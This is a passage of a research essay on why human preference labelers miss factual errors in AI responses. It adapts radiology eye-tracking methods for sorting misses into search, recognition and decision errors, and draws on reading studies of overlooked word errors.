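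Labelers say they care about accuracy when researchers ask them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was below 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for claims, others expert opinions, and others unpopular views. Two labelers who both care about the truth could therefore disagree about which response is more truthful.

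Errors seem easier to miss when the material is dense. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let wrong but well-written answers pass. They also tended to confuse correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The study changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

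Findeis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that style influences judgments, a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which an assertive tone affected how many factual errors people thought a response contained. That could happen even if people read every word, because a confident sentence gives them less reason to doubt it.

Without a record of reading, all these results are evidence that labels overlook factual errors, but not that labelers failed to look at them.

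### Nobody has yet recorded labelers with known errors

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine preference labeling, a record of gaze or reading, and known error locations. The closest studies each lack one of the three.

| Study | What people compared | Record of reading or gaze | Known error locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Responses averaging 136 words | Mouse-reveal reading | No |
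| Chang and colleagues | Answers to their own questions | Webcam and mouse | No |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Responses averaging 58 words | Laboratory eye tracker | No |
| He and colleagues | Passages averaging 65 words | Laboratory eye tracker | No |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | AI-made images | Laboratory eye tracker | No |
| Findeis and colleagues | Long factual responses | None | Yes |

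Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mention a 2023 eye-tracking dataset for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up). They do not count it as a preference dataset, and describe their own as the first eye-tracking preference dataset.

Several of the gaze studies also made choices that were sensible for studying preferences but left few errors that a labeler could have caught by looking. Papadopoulos and colleagues excluded image pairs with severe visual defects and did not examine whether viewers looked at the defects that remained. Chang and colleagues chose topics that their workers had heard of but did not know well, and chose widely used models whose answers usually had no errors obvious to such readers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues let participants skip up to a third of the prompts if they felt unqualified to judge them.

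PreferRead is more promising, because its recordings are public and someone could still mark the errors in its responses. De Langis and colleagues print one example of what this might reveal. A user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other goes off topic and claims that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The recording shows that the labeler lingered on the mayonnaise claim and then chose the reply containing it.

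## Telling errors never looked at from errors looked at and passed over

A labeler who lingers on a false claim and still chooses the reply containing it clearly saw the claim. Most misses are harder to classify. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody, who studied how radiologists read X-rays, used eye-tracking to sort misses into search, recognition and decision errors. Radiology researchers still use their method, and much of it can be adapted to text.

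### The 1978 procedure

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. They then classified each missed nodule by how close the radiologist's gaze had come to it and how long it had stayed there:

1. Mark where the target is on the image.
2. Add a margin around it, because people can recognise things slightly to the side of where they are looking. The area around the point of gaze in which they can do this is the useful field of view.
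3. Add up all the time the eyes spent inside the margin, which gives the dwell time.
4. If the eyes never entered the margin, count a search error. If they did, count a recognition error when the dwell time is below a cut-off and a decision error when it is above.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the margin as 2.8 degrees (nearly three centimetres on a screen at ordinary viewing distance) and the cut-off as 600 milliseconds. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

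The cut-off is based on the idea that a radiologist who looks only briefly has not picked the nodule out from the background (a recognition error), while one who looks for longer has seen something suspicious and wrongly dismissed it (a decision error). This split is inferred from timing alone, so it is less certain than the finding that radiologists had looked at or near 70% of the nodules they missed.

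### How the margin and cut-off change the result

Suppose a reader's gaze comes within two degrees of a target, but no closer, and stays there for 500 milliseconds. Under the rules above, this is a recognition error. It would be a decision error if the cut-off were 480 milliseconds, and a search error if the margin were 1.5 degrees.

In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) counted a look if it landed within 1.5 degrees of the target's centre or inside a box drawn around the target. They used a cut-off of 480 milliseconds, which they give as the 1978 figure. Other accounts of the method use one second.

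A wider margin can only lower the number of search errors. It can also turn recognition errors into decision errors by adding to the dwell time. A higher cut-off turns decision errors into recognition errors but does not affect search errors.

The right margin is uncertain even for lung nodules. Wu and Wolfe cite one study in which the most effective field for finding them had a radius of 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection fell by half at five degrees from the point of gaze. They consider it safer to compare how much of an image people looked at in two conditions than to give a percentage. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* used a field 2.5 degrees across instead of the more common five, partly because novices may take in less at each fixation. Some studies use two margins. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* counted a lesion as fixated if it fell within a circle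 two degrees across but measured coverage with a circle five degrees across, so a reader could "cover" a lesion and still make a search error on it.

Using a generous margin also means counting things as seen that readers did not take in. Wolfe and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 17 people, mostly radiologists, as they looked for masses in mammograms. When a reader's gaze was within two degrees of a mass they had not yet looked at, their next eye movement went to it only about 30% of the time. The researchers concluded that people sample the area around each fixation rather than process everything in it.

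The main criticism of the cut-off is that a single value cannot suit every target. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Experts also tend to spend less time on a nodule than trainees do, so more of the experts' misses count as recognition errors.

*Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, by Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), suggests that recognition takes less than 600 milliseconds. Three viewers looked directly at a marked spot on an X-ray for 60 to 480 milliseconds and judged whether it contained a nodule. Their detection rate stopped improving at 180 milliseconds. With the faintest nodules, they were right only about half the time, even at the longest exposure. But these viewers knew where to look, and a radiologist searching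 a whole film may need longer.

One reply to the criticism is to estimate the cut-off separately for each task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* describes an experiment in which Cain and colleagues did this with thousands of recorded searches. Their cut-off was about a quarter as long as the usual one in radiology, but they found little evidence of a clear divide between recognition and decision errors. People may gather evidence gradually while they look at something, and could miss it at any point. If so, a better cut-off would make the categories more consistent, but they still would not be distinct kinds of error.

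The choice of cut-off matters less when people look for a long time. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* covers a chest X-ray study in which readers looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed. These misses count as decision errors under all three cut-offs.

Where timing is ambiguous, having people talk through their search can help. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists did this so that researchers could tell when the radiologists had consciously considered an abnormality. Fewer misses counted as decision errors by this method than under a dwell-time rule. But talking also reduced the misses the study was investigating, so it probably changed how the radiologists searched.

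Whether a person looks back at an error is another clue. Carmody and colleagues found that, in a free search, radiologists moved their gaze at least five degrees away and then returned to 86% of the nodules that they looked at but did not report. The researchers took this as a sign that the radiologists had noticed a possible nodule, compared it with normal anatomy and decided against it.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

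The 30% from 1978 is a share of misses. It does not mean that radiologists failed to look at 30% of the nodules, or that they missed 30% of the nodules they didn't look at. Suppose a set of responses contains N errors. A labeler never looks at U of them, misses M of them, and both misses and never looks at B of them. Then:

- a = U/N is how often the labeler never looks at an error.
- b = B/U is how often the labeler misses an error they never looked at.
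- c = B/M is the share of all misses that the labeler never looked at.

If m = M/N is the overall miss rate, then c = a × b / m. So c depends on how well people recognise the errors they look at, as well as on how much they read.

A study of lung CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices through the chest, illustrates this. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the scans contained 157 nodules, and that 990 of 992 correct detections were close to the reader's gaze. So b was close to 100%: readers almost never found a nodule without looking near it. The reader who was worst at recognising nodules looked at 100 and identified 47. The best looked at 124 and identified 103. If neither found any without looking, the results were:

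| | Worst at recognising | Best at recognising |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at | 57 | 33 |
| Looked at but missed | 53 | 21 |
| a (share of nodules never looked at) | 36% | 21% |
| c (share of misses never looked at) | 52% | 61% |

The better reader looked at more of the nodules, but search errors made up a higher share of their misses because they missed so few of the nodules they looked at. A high c therefore doesn't prove careless reading.

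Different claims about labelers need different quantities:

| Claim | Quantity needed |
|---|---|
| Labelers leave many errors unread | a |
| An error that a labeler doesn't look at will get past them | b |
| Most misses happen because labelers never look | c |
| Making labelers read everything would prevent most misses | c, and the miss rate for errors they do look at |

The last claim needs two figures because people also miss things they look at. The weaker CT reader identified only 47% of the nodules they looked at. If the 57 nodules they never looked at were equally difficult, the reader would have identified about 27 of them by looking at them all, and missed the other 30.

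### Adapting the procedure to text

To use this procedure, a project has to know which errors a labeler missed. A preference alone does not show that, so the project also has to ask labelers to mark each error they notice.

For a wrong word or number, the target is easy to define, such as "1924" in the Panama Canal reply. But the margin has to be smaller than for a nodule, because the useful field of view is much smaller for reading letters than for finding nodules. In the single-spaced, 20-point type discussed earlier, a margin of 2.8 degrees would extend about eight letters to each side and four lines up and down, so a labeler who stopped reading three lines before the date would count as having looked at it.

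The margin around an error in text should stay on the same line and extend further before the error than after it, because readers of English see more letters to the right of a fixation than to the left. A strict rule would count only fixations on "1924" itself. A looser rule could also count fixations up to 14 letters before it or three letters after it. Reporting both would show how much the results depend on the rule.

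The 600-millisecond cut-off also needs to change. Readers in the laboratory recordings described earlier spent about 300 to 340 milliseconds in total on a word, so most wrong words that people read normally would count as recognition errors. It would be better to compare the time a labeler spends on a wrong word with the time the same labeler spends on correct words of similar length and familiarity. Extra time on "1924" would suggest doubt, although reading times vary too much for this to settle a single case. Looking from "1924" to "1914" in the other reply and back would be stronger evidence that the labeler had noticed the conflict.

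A labeler can make a search error in two ways, by never scrolling to the paragraph that contains the mistake or by having it on the screen and not reading it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* makes the same distinction for stacks of scans, where a reader may never open the slice that contains an abnormality, or may open it and look elsewhere.

Some errors show up only when two sentences are compared. Suppose the Panama Canal reply began by saying that ships used the canal during the First World War, and ended by saying that it opened in 1924. A labeler has to read both sentences to find the contradiction, so both are targets, and failing to look at either one is a search error. If a labeler has an 80% chance of looking at each sentence, and the two chances are independent, they will look at both only 64% of the time. Even then, they may have forgotten the first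 sentence by the time they reach the second.

If a reply about a medicine leaves out the maximum dose, there are no words for the labeler to look at. The dose could have appeared anywhere, so the labeler can be sure it is missing only after reading the whole reply. The nearest equivalent of a search error is leaving part of the reply unread. Omissions have no dwell time to separate recognition errors from decision errors, so it makes sense to count them separately.

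### Errors the labeler could not have recognised

If a labeler reads "1924" correctly but does not know when the canal opened, the miss does not fit any of the three categories well. It would count as a recognition or decision error by dwell time, but looking longer would not have helped.

Radiology has a similar problem with lesions that are too faint to see. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (Kavuri, Gifford and Das, 2026) adds a category for missing these, alongside search, recognition and decision errors. Six physicists and engineers searched simulated breast images for lesions. One of them then viewed the images again with a box around each lesion and rated how visible it was. Images without a lesion had a box in a random place, and a lesion counted as "not visible" if its rating was no higher than 90% of the ratings for these empty boxes. Of all the lesions,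 25% were missed and not visible, compared with 11% for decision errors and 4% each for recognition and search errors. Without the extra category, more than half of the misses would have been wrongly counted as failures of attention or judgment.

A labeling project could do something similar by showing labelers the sentence about the canal's opening after they finish and asking whether it is true. It should mix in true sentences, because otherwise labelers could learn to call everything false. Kavuri and colleagues relied on one person's ratings for all six observers, but labelers' knowledge varies so much that each would need to answer for themselves.

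Kavuri and colleagues also put a lesion in the "not visible" category whether or not the observer had looked at it. For labeling, it is better to record reading and knowledge separately, because a labeler may have skipped a date that they could not have checked from memory anyway:

| | Knows the sentence is false when asked | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at it | Needs to read it | Needs to read it and have a way to check it |
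| Looked at it | Had the knowledge but did not use it | Needs a source or a specialist |

Repeating the task is a less direct test. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish misses caused by bad luck from those caused by something about the target or scene. The second kind are likely to happen again when people see the same display twice. A labeler who doesn't know when the canal opened will probably miss the wrong date both times, but so will one who always skips the last paragraph. A repeated miss is therefore evidence of missing knowledge only if a record also shows that the labeler read the sentence.

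## Missed lesions in radiology and how many were never looked at

The radiologists in the 1978 study never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed. In later eye-tracking studies, the share ranged from zero to about 60%. It is usually low when the whole image fits on one screen and higher when the reader has to scroll through a stack of images, but it also depends on how easy the target is to recognise.

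### Chest X-rays and mammograms

When radiologists miss a nodule on a chest X-ray, they have usually looked at it. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists as they searched 45 X-rays for 33 nodules. They looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, and about twice as long at the nodules they reported. In the full test set of 81 nodules, the missed ones were not measurably smaller, fainter or blurrier than the others. The researchers concluded that most misses were failures of interpretation, because normal structures in the chest can look very much like nodules.

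Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, showed 30 chest X-rays containing 28 nodules to 40 people with different amounts of training. The ten experts together missed 77 of a possible 280 nodules. They never looked at 13 of these (17%), looked at 37 for less than a second, and looked at the other 27 for longer. The study only counted looks that fell within a narrow box, one and a half times as wide as the nodule, so 17% may be too high.

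Ten people with no experience of medical images missed 157 nodules and had never looked at 34 of them (22%). They missed 80 more than the experts, but had looked at 59 of those 80. Both groups spent about half a minute on each X-ray. The experts did better mostly by recognising nodules, and much less by looking in more of the right places.

Search errors seem to be somewhat more common in mammography. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, cite estimates that radiologists never searched the area containing the lesion in 24% to 36% of their misses. They also cite a finding that radiologists inspected only about half of a mammogram before deciding it was clear.

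### How losses multiply in lung CT

Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, asked 13 radiologists to find every nodule in 40 CT scans. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial nodules, each five millimetres wide, at random places in the lungs. They recorded the radiologists' gaze, and also their scrolling so that they knew which slice of the scan each person was looking at. They counted a nodule as looked at if the person's gaze came within 50 pixels (about three centimetres) of it.

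The radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds on each scan and searched 26.7% of the lung tissue. Each looked at between 86 and 143 nodules and reported between 47 and 114. Together they made 992 of a possible 2,041 correct detections, or 49%.

On average, the radiologists looked at about 75% of the nodules and found 49%. They found almost none without looking near them, so they must have recognised about 65% of the ones they looked at (0.49 / 0.75 ≈ 0.65). They never looked at about 25% of the nodules and missed 51%, so roughly half of their misses were search errors.

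The radiologist who was worst at recognising nodules, described in the previous section, looked at 100 nodules and reported 47. The table gives estimates of how many that radiologist would have found by looking at 143 nodules (the most any reader looked at), by recognising 83% of the nodules looked at (the highest share of any reader), or by doing both. The estimates assume that the extra nodules would have been no harder to recognise.

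| Change | Looked at | Recognised | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 47% | 47 |
| Looks at more nodules | 143 | 47% | 67 |
| Recognises more of them | 100 | 83% | 83 |
| Both | 143 | 83% | 119 |

Looking at more nodules increases the number found by 20, and recognising them better increases it by 36. Doing both increases it by 72, more than the sum of the two, because someone who is better at recognising nodules is more likely to recognise each extra one they look at.

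Even the most successful reader missed nodules in both ways. This reader reported 114 nodules and recognized at most 83% of those they looked at, so they must have looked at about 137 or more. That means they never looked at 14 to 20 nodules, and looked at but missed 23 to 29.

Radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules. The correlation was 0.62, so the amount searched accounted for about 38% of the variation between readers, though 13 readers are too few for a precise estimate. In AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, Rubin described "a remarkable variation" in how well radiologists picked up nodules with their peripheral vision. The radiologists also differed in how often they missed nodules at the centre of their gaze.

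Peripheral vision probably explains how the radiologists looked at so many nodules while searching so little of the lung. The nodules were in random places, so someone who searched 27% of the tissue with nothing to guide them would have looked at about 42 of the 157, but the average radiologist looked at nearly three times as many. Some nodules must have drawn the eye, perhaps because small nodules seem to pop in and out of view as a radiologist scrolls.

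### Scanners and drillers

Radiologists scroll through a scan in different ways. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a lung CT experiment in which Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists. Some, whom the researchers called drillers, looked at one part of the image while they scrolled through the whole depth of the lung, then moved to another part and did the same. Others, called scanners, looked all over each slice before moving slowly to the next, and might go through the stack only once.

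Scanners made more search errors than drillers. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers, presumably as shares of their misses. These figures are approximate at best, since Drew and colleagues' own paper does not give them. They also do not show that drilling caused the difference. Drillers may have had more practice, since they read about 45 chest CT scans a week and scanners read about 20.

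Later research has not found drilling to be better in every setting. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* mentions a study of abdominal and pelvic CT in which drillers were no more accurate than scanners. Zhang and Eckstein, in *When to Drill and When to Scan*, write that it is still unknown when and why one method works better than the other.

How often a reader scrolls through a scan may matter more than how they move their eyes. In *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, 20 readers, mostly trainee radiologists, searched liver scans of 100 slices each for artificial tumours. The researchers counted each reader's passes, meaning scrolls in one direction before turning back. When the tumours were faint, readers who made many passes missed an estimated 6% to 12% of them without ever looking at them, compared with 16% to 21% for readers who made few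 passes. An eye-movement measure that researchers had used to separate scanners from drillers did not predict search errors.

The number of passes made no detectable difference to how often readers missed tumours they had looked at. This would be expected if going back through the scan helps readers look at more of it but not recognise what they see. However, the readers chose their own methods, and those who made more passes also took longer, typically 100 to 131 seconds compared with 64 to 91. The extra time, or some other difference between the groups, could explain the result.

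### Does more material mean more search errors?

| Material | Readers and targets | Never looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Manning and colleagues) | 4 radiologists, 33 nodules | None of the misses |
| Chest X-rays (Donovan and Litchfield) | 10 experts, 28 nodules | 17% of misses |
| Chest X-rays (Donovan and Litchfield) | 10 untrained people, 28 nodules | 22% of misses |
| Mammograms (estimates cited by Diaz and colleagues) | Radiologists | 24–36% of misses |
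| Lung CT (Drew and colleagues) | 24 radiologists | About 30% of misses for drillers and 60% for scanners |
| Lung CT (Rubin and colleagues) | 13 radiologists, 157 nodules | About half of misses, estimated from averages |
| Liver CT (*Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*) | 20 readers, 45 faint tumours | 6–12% of all tumours with many passes, 16–21% with few |

The liver figures are shares of all the tumours, so they are not comparable with the rest. The other rows suggest that never looking accounts for a larger share of the misses when there is more material to search. A chest X-ray is one image, while a chest CT can have up to 1,000 slices, and a small nodule appears on only a handful of them. Wolfe suggests that people find it harder to keep track of where they have searched in a stack of slices, and may think they have examined more of it than they have.

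But the share of search errors can also rise because people recognise more of what they look at, as it did for the better CT reader in the previous section. CT slices may make nodules easier to recognise, because they remove most of the overlap with ribs and blood vessels that makes nodules ambiguous on an X-ray.

The share of all nodules that readers looked at is better evidence, because it does not depend on how well they recognised nodules. Donovan and Litchfield's experts looked at 92% of the nodules on X-rays, while Rubin's radiologists looked at about 75% of those on CT. This suggests that people look at less of what matters in a large scan. But Rubin's nodules were smaller than most of those on the X-rays, which probably explains some of the difference.

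The pattern has exceptions. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* describes one study in which readers moved through a three-dimensional reconstruction of the inside of the colon and made almost no search errors. In three-dimensional breast scans, about half of the missed tiny specks of calcium were search errors, but most of the missed masses were recognition errors. Readers can often detect a mass with their peripheral vision, but they can easily scroll past a speck unless they look straight at it.

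Search errors can also account for most misses on a single screen. Diaz and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people had not looked at 75% to 85% of the targets they missed. Targets in such experiments are often simple shapes that people recognise easily once they look at them, so there are few other ways to miss them.

Never looking at the target is therefore likely to matter most when there is a lot of material and the target is hard to notice in peripheral vision. An error in a long response meets both conditions. A labeler comparing two short replies is more like someone reading an X-ray, who has everything on one screen and time to look at all of it.

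### Misses after a first finding

People are less likely to find a target if they have already found another one in the same image. Radiologists first noticed this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which does not assume a cause. In a typical experiment, researchers add an artificial nodule to a copy of an X-ray that shows a real abnormality. Readers are less likely to report the real abnormality when the nodule is present. Adamo and colleagues report that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

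Radiologists usually look at the second target in an image, even when they miss it. One chest X-ray study found that readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, while people searching for the letter T among Ls in laboratory tasks had looked at only about half of theirs. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while the letters could be anywhere. Abnormalities are also harder to tell from their surroundings than a T is from an L, so readers are more likely to look at one without recognising it.

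These recordings are evidence that people don't simply stop after a first finding. In another experiment, people rarely stopped searching immediately after finding one target. But stopping early does explain some misses, because people who searched for less time after the first target were more likely to miss the second. People who expected a second target searched for longer.

Two other explanations can account for targets that people look at and still miss, though no single explanation fits all the results. Finding one target may prepare a person to see more of the same kind, so they overlook a different kind. Keeping the first target in mind may also use up attention or memory that they need to find the second. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they found it, which supports the second explanation.

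The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate, because people tend to find the easier of two targets first and would often have had trouble finding the second anyway. Adamo and colleagues describe better comparisons that allow for this, and in those the effect is smaller but does not disappear. If the effect also occurs in reading, a labeler who spots a wrong date in the first paragraph of a response would be more likely to overlook an invented statistic in the third.

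Wolfe compares deciding when to stop searching a scan to deciding when to leave a blueberry bush. To pick as many berries as possible, a picker should move on when the bush's yield falls below the average for the field, even though some berries remain. A radiologist who did the same would leave a scan before finding every tumour, and Wolfe considers it an open question whether radiologists do this. Labelers paid by the comparison have a similar incentive to move on once further reading seems unlikely to change their choice.

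### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe gives the rate in North American breast cancer screening as three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist might read 250 to 330 cases for each one with cancer, but in many laboratory experiments half the images contain a target. Rubin's scans contained about four nodules each, so the radiologists had constant reminders of what they were looking for.

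When targets are rare, people can become more reluctant to say that one is present, and may dismiss a target while looking straight at it. Diaz and colleagues link rarity to this kind of miss. People can also stop searching sooner, which leaves more of the image unexamined.

Telling radiologists to expect more or fewer abnormalities does not seem to have the same effect. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reviews chest X-ray studies in which readers took 2.32 seconds longer to decide when they expected many abnormalities, but were no more accurate. Changing what readers expect may have less effect than having them read hundreds of cases with nothing to find.

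If this holds for labelers, they would miss a larger share of mistakes as AI models make fewer of them. A labeler who has checked 50 dates and found them all correct has less reason to check the next one. Experiments in which most responses contain an error could therefore overestimate how many errors labelers catch in ordinary work.

### Failing to see a gorilla

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people counting passes in a ball game often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. During the experiment on scanners and drillers, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested radiologists similarly by placing a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla across five slices of a chest CT scan. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists reported it.

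Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, so most of these misses were not search errors. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. Wolfe argues that searching for those properties guided their attention away from the gorilla. He adds that they were not bad radiologists and that the same limits apply to everyone.

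People may partly process a target without becoming aware of it. SR Research's *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules* summarises a 2025 study by DiGirolamo and colleagues, who propose that this happens with nodules that radiologists look at but do not report. This explanation is possible but not established, because the study included only six radiologists and SR Research sells eye trackers.

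The gorilla experiment suggests that labelers might miss errors when a project directs their attention elsewhere. A labeler judging tone or checking whether a reply follows the requested format could read a false statement without recognizing it as a problem.

### Where the comparison with labelers breaks down

Radiologists train for years to recognise abnormalities. Many labelers have no special training in finding errors, so the untrained group in Donovan and Litchfield may be a closer match. That group looked at 87% of the nodules but reported only 44%. If labelers are similar, they will miss many errors in short responses that they have read in full.

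The radiologists also knew what they were looking for. Researchers asked them to find nodules or tumours, and the readers in the liver study knew that every scan contained at least one. Preference labelers have to choose the better response, and they might not search for errors when they do. Those who do search have no single kind of target to picture, since an error could be a wrong year, an invented source or a faulty step in an argument. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, people search less effectively when they have only a vague idea of the target.

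Some of the nodules in Rubin's study drew the eye, but the Spanish reading experiments suggested that a false sentence is unlikely to. A labeler who reads 27% of a response should therefore expect to see only about 27% of its errors if they are scattered at random. That coverage is normal for an expert reading a CT scan but would be poor for a labeler.

Labelers also read some errors that they could not have recognised, such as a wrong date for an event they know little about. These misses lower the share of search errors in the total, while the lack of anything to draw the eye raises it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so none of the radiology percentages can be used as an estimate for labelers.

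## Errors that readers and proofreaders miss while looking at them

Labelers read text, so research on readers is a closer comparison than radiology. Readers in these studies missed many errors in words they had looked at. Huang and Staub (2021) review this work in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*. They begin with the opening of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, altered to repeat a "the", omit a "to" and swap two words, and they expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors.

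### The repeated "the"

Staub's laboratory tested whether people miss a repeated word because their eyes skip one of the copies. An eye tracker recorded 51 students as they read single sentences, each of which had four versions:

- "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet" (correct)
- "off the the swing" (repeated "the")
- "off the swing swing" (repeated noun)
- "off swing" (missing "the")

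Each student read nine sentences of each kind, mixed with 72 correct sentences on other subjects. After the test sentences they said whether anything was wrong, and after the others they answered a comprehension question, which made the task feel less like proofreading.

The students noticed the repeated noun 90% of the time, the missing "the" 67% of the time, and the repeated "the" only 46% of the time. They reported an error in just 3% of the correct sentences, so they were not simply guessing. What they noticed depended partly on where their eyes had landed the first time they read the phrase:

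| Copies of "the" looked at | Share of trials | Noticed the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 66% |
| Only the first | 33% | 34% |
| Only the second | 36% | 46% |
| Neither | 10% | 45% |

Students who looked at both copies noticed the repetition more often, but they still missed it a third of the time. When the repeated word was a noun, looking at both copies made almost no difference. Students noticed the repetition 92% of the time when they had looked at both and about 90% when they had looked at only one.

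Skipping explains some of the misses but not most of them. If the students had looked at both copies every time, and noticed the repetition 66% of the time, the miss rate would have fallen only from 54% to 34%, so more than 60% of the misses would have remained. This is true even though a strict rule would classify 87% of the misses as search errors. That rule counts a search error whenever the eyes skipped either copy, because a reader needs both to see a repetition.

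Huang and Staub describe two smaller studies that also suggest readers miss errors they look at. In one, 17 children aged seven and eight read the same sentences. They read slowly, skipped few of the important words and often looked at both copies of "the". Yet they reported an error in only 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the", about as often as they wrongly reported one in correct sentences. In the other, adults saw sentences one word at a time, so they could not skip anything. In preliminary data, they missed about 20% of swapped words, compared with about 14% when they read normally.

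### What readers take in from words they skip

Readers may take in a word even when their eyes skip it. Gordon, Plummer and Choi (2013) report that people skip about 15% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and that skipping depends on which word it is as well as how long it is, so readers must pick up something about a word before their eyes reach it. Huang and Staub add that people tend to skip a predictable word only if they can see it out of the corner of their eye. If a different word replaces it, they usually look at that word.

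Students who looked directly at only one copy of a repeated noun noticed the repetition about 90% of the time, so they must usually have identified the other copy without looking directly at it. The nouns were only three to six letters long, which made this easier.

People also skip short words by accident, when their eyes jump further than intended. Such accidents may be common, since Heilbron and colleagues found that word length and position explained most of the skipping in their recordings. A gap of one short word in a gaze record is therefore ambiguous, unlike a gap of several lines.

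### Silent correction

If people miss errors in words they have taken in, they may be correcting them without realising it. Writers make slips, and readers' eyes are not perfectly reliable, so the words a reader perceives are only evidence of what the writer meant. Under this theory, the reader settles on the most probable message by weighing two things: how likely the message was to begin with, and how easily an error could have turned it into the words perceived. In symbols,

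P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

This could explain why a repeated "the" is so much harder to notice than a repeated noun. Readers often identify "the" in their peripheral vision and then look directly at it anyway, so they take in the same word twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens in one phrase in 200, while one phrase in 1,000 really contains a repeated "the". In 200,000 phrases, readers would see about 1,000 false repetitions and 200 real ones, so they would be right to ignore an apparent "the the" five times out of six. If they took in a noun twice in only one phrase in 10,000, they would see about 20 false repetitions for every 200 real ones, and would usually be right to believe that the noun was repeated.

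Some experiments support the theory. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" tend to supply the missing "to" and conclude that the daughter received the candle. They are less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", perhaps because writers leave out small words more often than they add them. Readers also make fewer corrections when many of the other sentences in the experiment are implausible. But participants had to answer questions about what happened, and some may have noticed the error and given the sensible answer anyway.

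The eye movements are harder to explain. When students missed the repeated "the", they spent no longer on it and looked back no more often than when they read the single "the" in a correct sentence. When they noticed the repetition, they slowed down. Huang and Staub found the same with swapped words. The one exception was the missing "the". Students spent longer on the next noun whether or not they reported an error, perhaps because the noun no longer had a short, common word before it.

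We might expect readers to hesitate if they perceive an error and then correct it, but Huang and Staub suggest that the correction happens too quickly to interrupt their eye movements. A reader of "The boy on sat the school bus" may briefly hold "on" and "sat" in mind before fitting either into the sentence, and then choose the order that makes sense. The recordings fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which the reader never registers the error.

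Inattention probably causes some misses too. In one study of people reading stories, just before they missed an error, their eye movements depended less on how common each word was, a sign that their minds had wandered. But those errors were blatant, such as words swapped between distant parts of a sentence. In the experiments from Staub's laboratory, students did not read faster than usual when they missed an error, so skimming is not a good explanation for those misses.

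These results make it hard to sort labelers' misses by dwell time. Radiologists often linger on a nodule they miss, but a reader can pass over an error at normal speed. If a labeler looks at "1924" for an ordinary 300 milliseconds, the recording cannot show whether they misread the date or read it correctly and believed it.

A labeler who silently corrects an error while reading may also rate the response as if the error weren't there, but the reward model is trained on the text that contains it.

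### Words that are wrong only in meaning

A reader can spot a misspelling such as "trcak" from the word alone, but needs the surrounding words to see that "trial" should be "trail". Shafto, who studied proofreading at different ages, notes that young adults need more attention to find errors that depend on several words than errors within a single word, and more when the text is hard to understand. Factual errors in AI responses demand at least as much attention, because the sentence can be good English and the reader has to compare it with something they know.

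People often fail to make that comparison even when they know the relevant facts. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports that nearly 90% of people answered yes when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, although a man who has a widow is dead. Bohan's later experiments included a questionnaire to check what participants knew, which helps to distinguish failing to notice an error from not knowing the fact.

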